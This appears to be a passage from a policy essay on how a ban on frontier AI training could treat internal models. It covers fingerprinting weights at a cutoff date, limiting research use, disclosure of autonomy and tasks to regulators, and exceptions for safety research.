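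Kwon and Casper also observe that internal models can change continuously, because no customers depend on a stable version. A model that its developer calls finished might therefore still be in training. A regulator could require a fingerprint of the weights on the cutoff date and treat any later change as further training.

Lawmakers could let companies use half-trained models for ordinary work but not for AI research. Developers already draw a similar line for customers. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, Willison quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards that make Claude Fable 5 less helpful with building frontier language models. But Kwon and Casper point out that developers' own staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on such safeguards alone.

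A regulator would need to know how the company uses the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose which tasks their internal models do, how long the models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Companies could give sensitive details to regulators privately. The suggestions are meant for voluntary reports and existing laws, but under a ban, evaluators with access similar to that of staff could check the same things.

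A complete ban on research use would also prevent the model's use in safety research, which may be the work that supporters of a frontier ban most want done. An exception for approved safety projects would be sensible, though some of that work also helps developers make models more capable.

The rule on internal use also determines how strongly developers would rush to finish models before the cutoff. If finished models qualify and the company may use them for research, a developer has good reason to complete one in time even if it can never sell it. It wouldn't have to release the model early to qualify, though, so it could still test it properly. If the rule instead allowed sales after a safety review and limited research use to approved safety work, the developer would have a reason to submit the model for review rather than keep it private.
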